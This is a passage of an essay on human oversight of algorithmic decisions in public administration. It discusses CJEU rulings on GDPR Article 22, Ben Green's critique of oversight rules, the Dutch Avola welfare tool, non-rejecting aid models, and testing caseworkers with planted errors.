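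A system designed to advise officials could therefore legally count as one that makes the decision, if officials follow its score closely enough. The ruling concerned private companies and a loan, so courts would still have to decide how far it applies to an agency that calculates its own scores.

They would also need a way to tell whether officials draw strongly on a score. A low override rate, like that of the Polish job-centre clerks, is not enough, because officials might have checked the tool's advice and found it good. A jump at the cut-off, which Rambjer looked for in Sweden and did not find, would be better evidence.

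Yet the Swedish officers' overrides seem to have made the allocation worse. The SCHUFA test measures how independently officials decide, so an agency whose officials ignore good advice could pass it. Passing would give the agency more freedom under Article 22 without showing that its clients were better protected.

### What explanation people can demand

When Article 22 applies, the person can ask for meaningful information about the logic of the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered how much information that includes. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit too low. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but she could not work out from this how it had reached her score.

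An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received enough information, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already complied. A second court then asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify these answers.

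The Court of Justice required less. A company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their data it used, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The explanation must also enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company need not hand over the algorithm, and if it claims a trade secret, an authority or court weighs the competing interests. The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

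This kind of explanation could help a client more than it helps an official, because the client has independent information about her own life. If she learns that her score was lowered by a debt recorded as unpaid, which she paid years ago, she can get the record corrected. She is much less able to tell whether a real debt deserved so much weight. The expert's longer list would have let CK recompute her score, but a full formula for a model that combines hundreds of decision trees would be of little use to her.

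An explanation of one score is also less useful when places are scarce. A housing applicant might learn why she scored 6 but not why the family ahead of her scored 7, and that family's privacy is a good reason not to tell her.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these give people a false sense of security. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by computer, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

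Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies ask of them. He cites evidence that they follow bad advice, reject good advice and struggle to judge how accurate an algorithm is. Green, as quoted by Wilson and colleagues, calls the belief that people can oversee algorithms effectively "an uninterrogated assumption".

His second objection follows from the first. If officials cannot catch errors, promising human oversight makes a flawed tool acceptable without making it safer. An agency can answer criticism of the model by saying that an official oversees it, and can blame that official for not intervening when something goes wrong.

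Green proposes "institutional oversight." Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and provide evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Article 14, by contrast, requires the overseer to have certain abilities and powers, but doesn't require an experiment to test whether these improve decisions.

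### Replies to Green

Supporters of human oversight can reply that someone has to answer for a decision. A tribunal can ask an official why a family lost its benefits, and an agency can discipline an official who was careless. But if a caseworker could not have noticed the tool's error, it may be better to hold accountable the manager who chose the tool or the minister who approved it.

Applicants can also contest a decision if a person has the power to change it. This is a stronger reply, because an applicant who complains brings facts that the model lacked. But it does not require an official to check every recommendation, since an appeals officer could review only the disputed cases and spend more time on each. Many people never appeal, however, and a family in 300th place for housing may not receive a refusal that it could appeal.

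The third reply is that some overrides help, as the evidence from Allegheny County's hotline and the Colorado trial suggests. These cases are evidence against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but they give much weaker support to a general rule requiring human oversight. The Swedish officers and the food-benefit caseworkers could also disagree with the algorithm, and on average they used that power badly.

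Green's proposal doesn't depend on his most pessimistic claim. If oversight works in some offices and fails in others, a legislature cannot know in advance where it will work, so asking each agency for evidence is more sensible than assuming either result.

The proposal has drawbacks. Agencies have never had to prove that unaided officials make good decisions, so requiring proof only for new tools could preserve a worse process. A small council may also be unable to run a good study. One compromise would be a limited launch in which cases are randomly selected to come with advice, as in the two child-protection trials, with results required before the tool becomes permanent.

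### Avola

Caseworkers in one Dutch city use a program called Avola to help decide who can receive welfare benefits. In its public register of algorithms, the city labels Avola high-risk and states that it makes no decisions automatically, because the caseworker has the final say. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) used interviews and workshops with eight people to find out what outsiders could learn from the register. Four of the participants worked for the city, two for municipal ombudsmen, who handle citizens' grievances, and two for civil society organisations.

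Avola applies rules that people have written to reproduce benefits law, rather than a learned model. Legal experts check these rules. A caseworker with enough time could therefore verify a recommendation against the law. Avola may fall outside the AI Act, whose definition of AI is not meant to include systems that only follow rules written entirely by people.

One participant, a legal adviser, doubted that the caseworkers were as free as the register implied. The adviser suggested that they might lack time to disagree, and might be reluctant to write the report needed to justify departing from Avola's recommendation, knowing that quality-assurance staff would check it. The researchers did not interview any caseworkers or watch them decide cases.

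The suggestion is plausible, though, because Polish clerks also faced paperwork only when they disagreed with the computer. Abolishing the paperwork would leave auditors with no record of why officials disagreed. A city could instead keep it and require reasons for a random sample of agreements as well. This would make the work of agreeing and disagreeing more equal and show whether officials had looked at the file.

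The city let the researchers read its assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights. They found no evidence of violations but also found that nobody tracked error rates. The assessment described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". One city employee attributed the thin documentation to a lack of expertise or resources. Even a 1 percent error rate across 5,000 applications could give 50 households the wrong answer.

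De Troya and colleagues describe how such an error might go uncorrected. Suppose a government database contains outdated information about a man's income, and Avola recommends refusing him benefits. The caseworker trusts Avola because it applies the law, and refuses him. He complains, and the city passes the complaint to the caseworker handling his case, who may be the same person who missed the error. If the city treats each complaint separately, it may not notice that others have the same cause.

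The ombudsman might then ask how the city tested Avola. The assessment mentions legal tests before launch but does not describe them. The public register records that the city carried out the assessment, but not what it found. All the safeguards in this invented case are formally in place, but at each stage the person responsible lacks either independent information or a reason to look for it.

### Systems that may not refuse

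An agency could limit what the machine may do alone instead of asking a person to check everything. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes a model for distributing humanitarian aid. The model may build a queue for human review but may never reject anyone. Nobody has yet trained it on real data, so there is no evidence of how it would perform.

One-sided authority of this kind suits benefits that everyone eligible can receive. Suppose an office gets 1,000 applications and has ten minutes for each. If a system approves the 700 clearest cases, staff have about 33 minutes for each of the other 300. Wrong approvals cost money, but no one goes without the benefit because the system refused them. Article 22 would probably still require a law authorising automatic approvals. One danger is that staff, who would see only the applications the system had not approved, might come to regard them all as suspect.

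The approach protects people much less when places are scarce. If there are 50 flats for 500 households and staff review only the top 100, the model's ranking has in effect ruled out the other 400. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used phone records to rank households for aid. In an evaluation of its rural phase, the ranking missed 53 percent of the households it was meant to reach. A rule against automated rejection would not have helped them unless someone had looked further down the list. An agency could reserve some reviews for households chosen at random from the lower ranks, which would also show how often the model ranks households in serious need too low.

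### Testing the overseers

Planting errors would give an agency the kind of evidence Green wants. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice. A benefits agency could similarly mix copies of closed cases, some with deliberately wrong recommendations, into an official's normal work and withdraw them before they affected anyone.

The test must include correct recommendations as well, because an official who rejected everything would catch every planted error. Suppose officials see 50 wrong recommendations and 200 correct ones, and override 30 of the wrong ones and 10 of the correct ones. Then *c*, their success rate when the model is wrong, is 0.60, and *r*, their success rate when it is right, is 0.95. For yes-or-no decisions, rearranging the earlier inequality shows that these officials improve on the model only if its accuracy *a* satisfies

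*a* < *c*/(*c* + 1 − *r*) = 0.60/0.65 ≈ 0.92

A test of this size gives only a rough estimate. The true rate at which officials catch errors could plausibly be from 46 to 72 percent, which would put the threshold between 0.90 and 0.94. The uncertainty about how often they override correct advice matters more. Ten wrongful overrides out of 200 are consistent with a true rate of about 3 to 9 percent, which would put the threshold between 0.87 and 0.95. An agency therefore needs to test officials on far more correct recommendations than wrong ones, even if it worries mainly about the errors they miss.

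Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Testers can easily change a client's age or delete an illness, but officials may learn to spot such changes and still miss a model's tendency to underrate people who avoid doctors. Finding that tendency requires an institutional audit that compares recommendations with outcomes across thousands of cases. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act facilitate one part of this by letting agencies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they do not require agencies to look for it.
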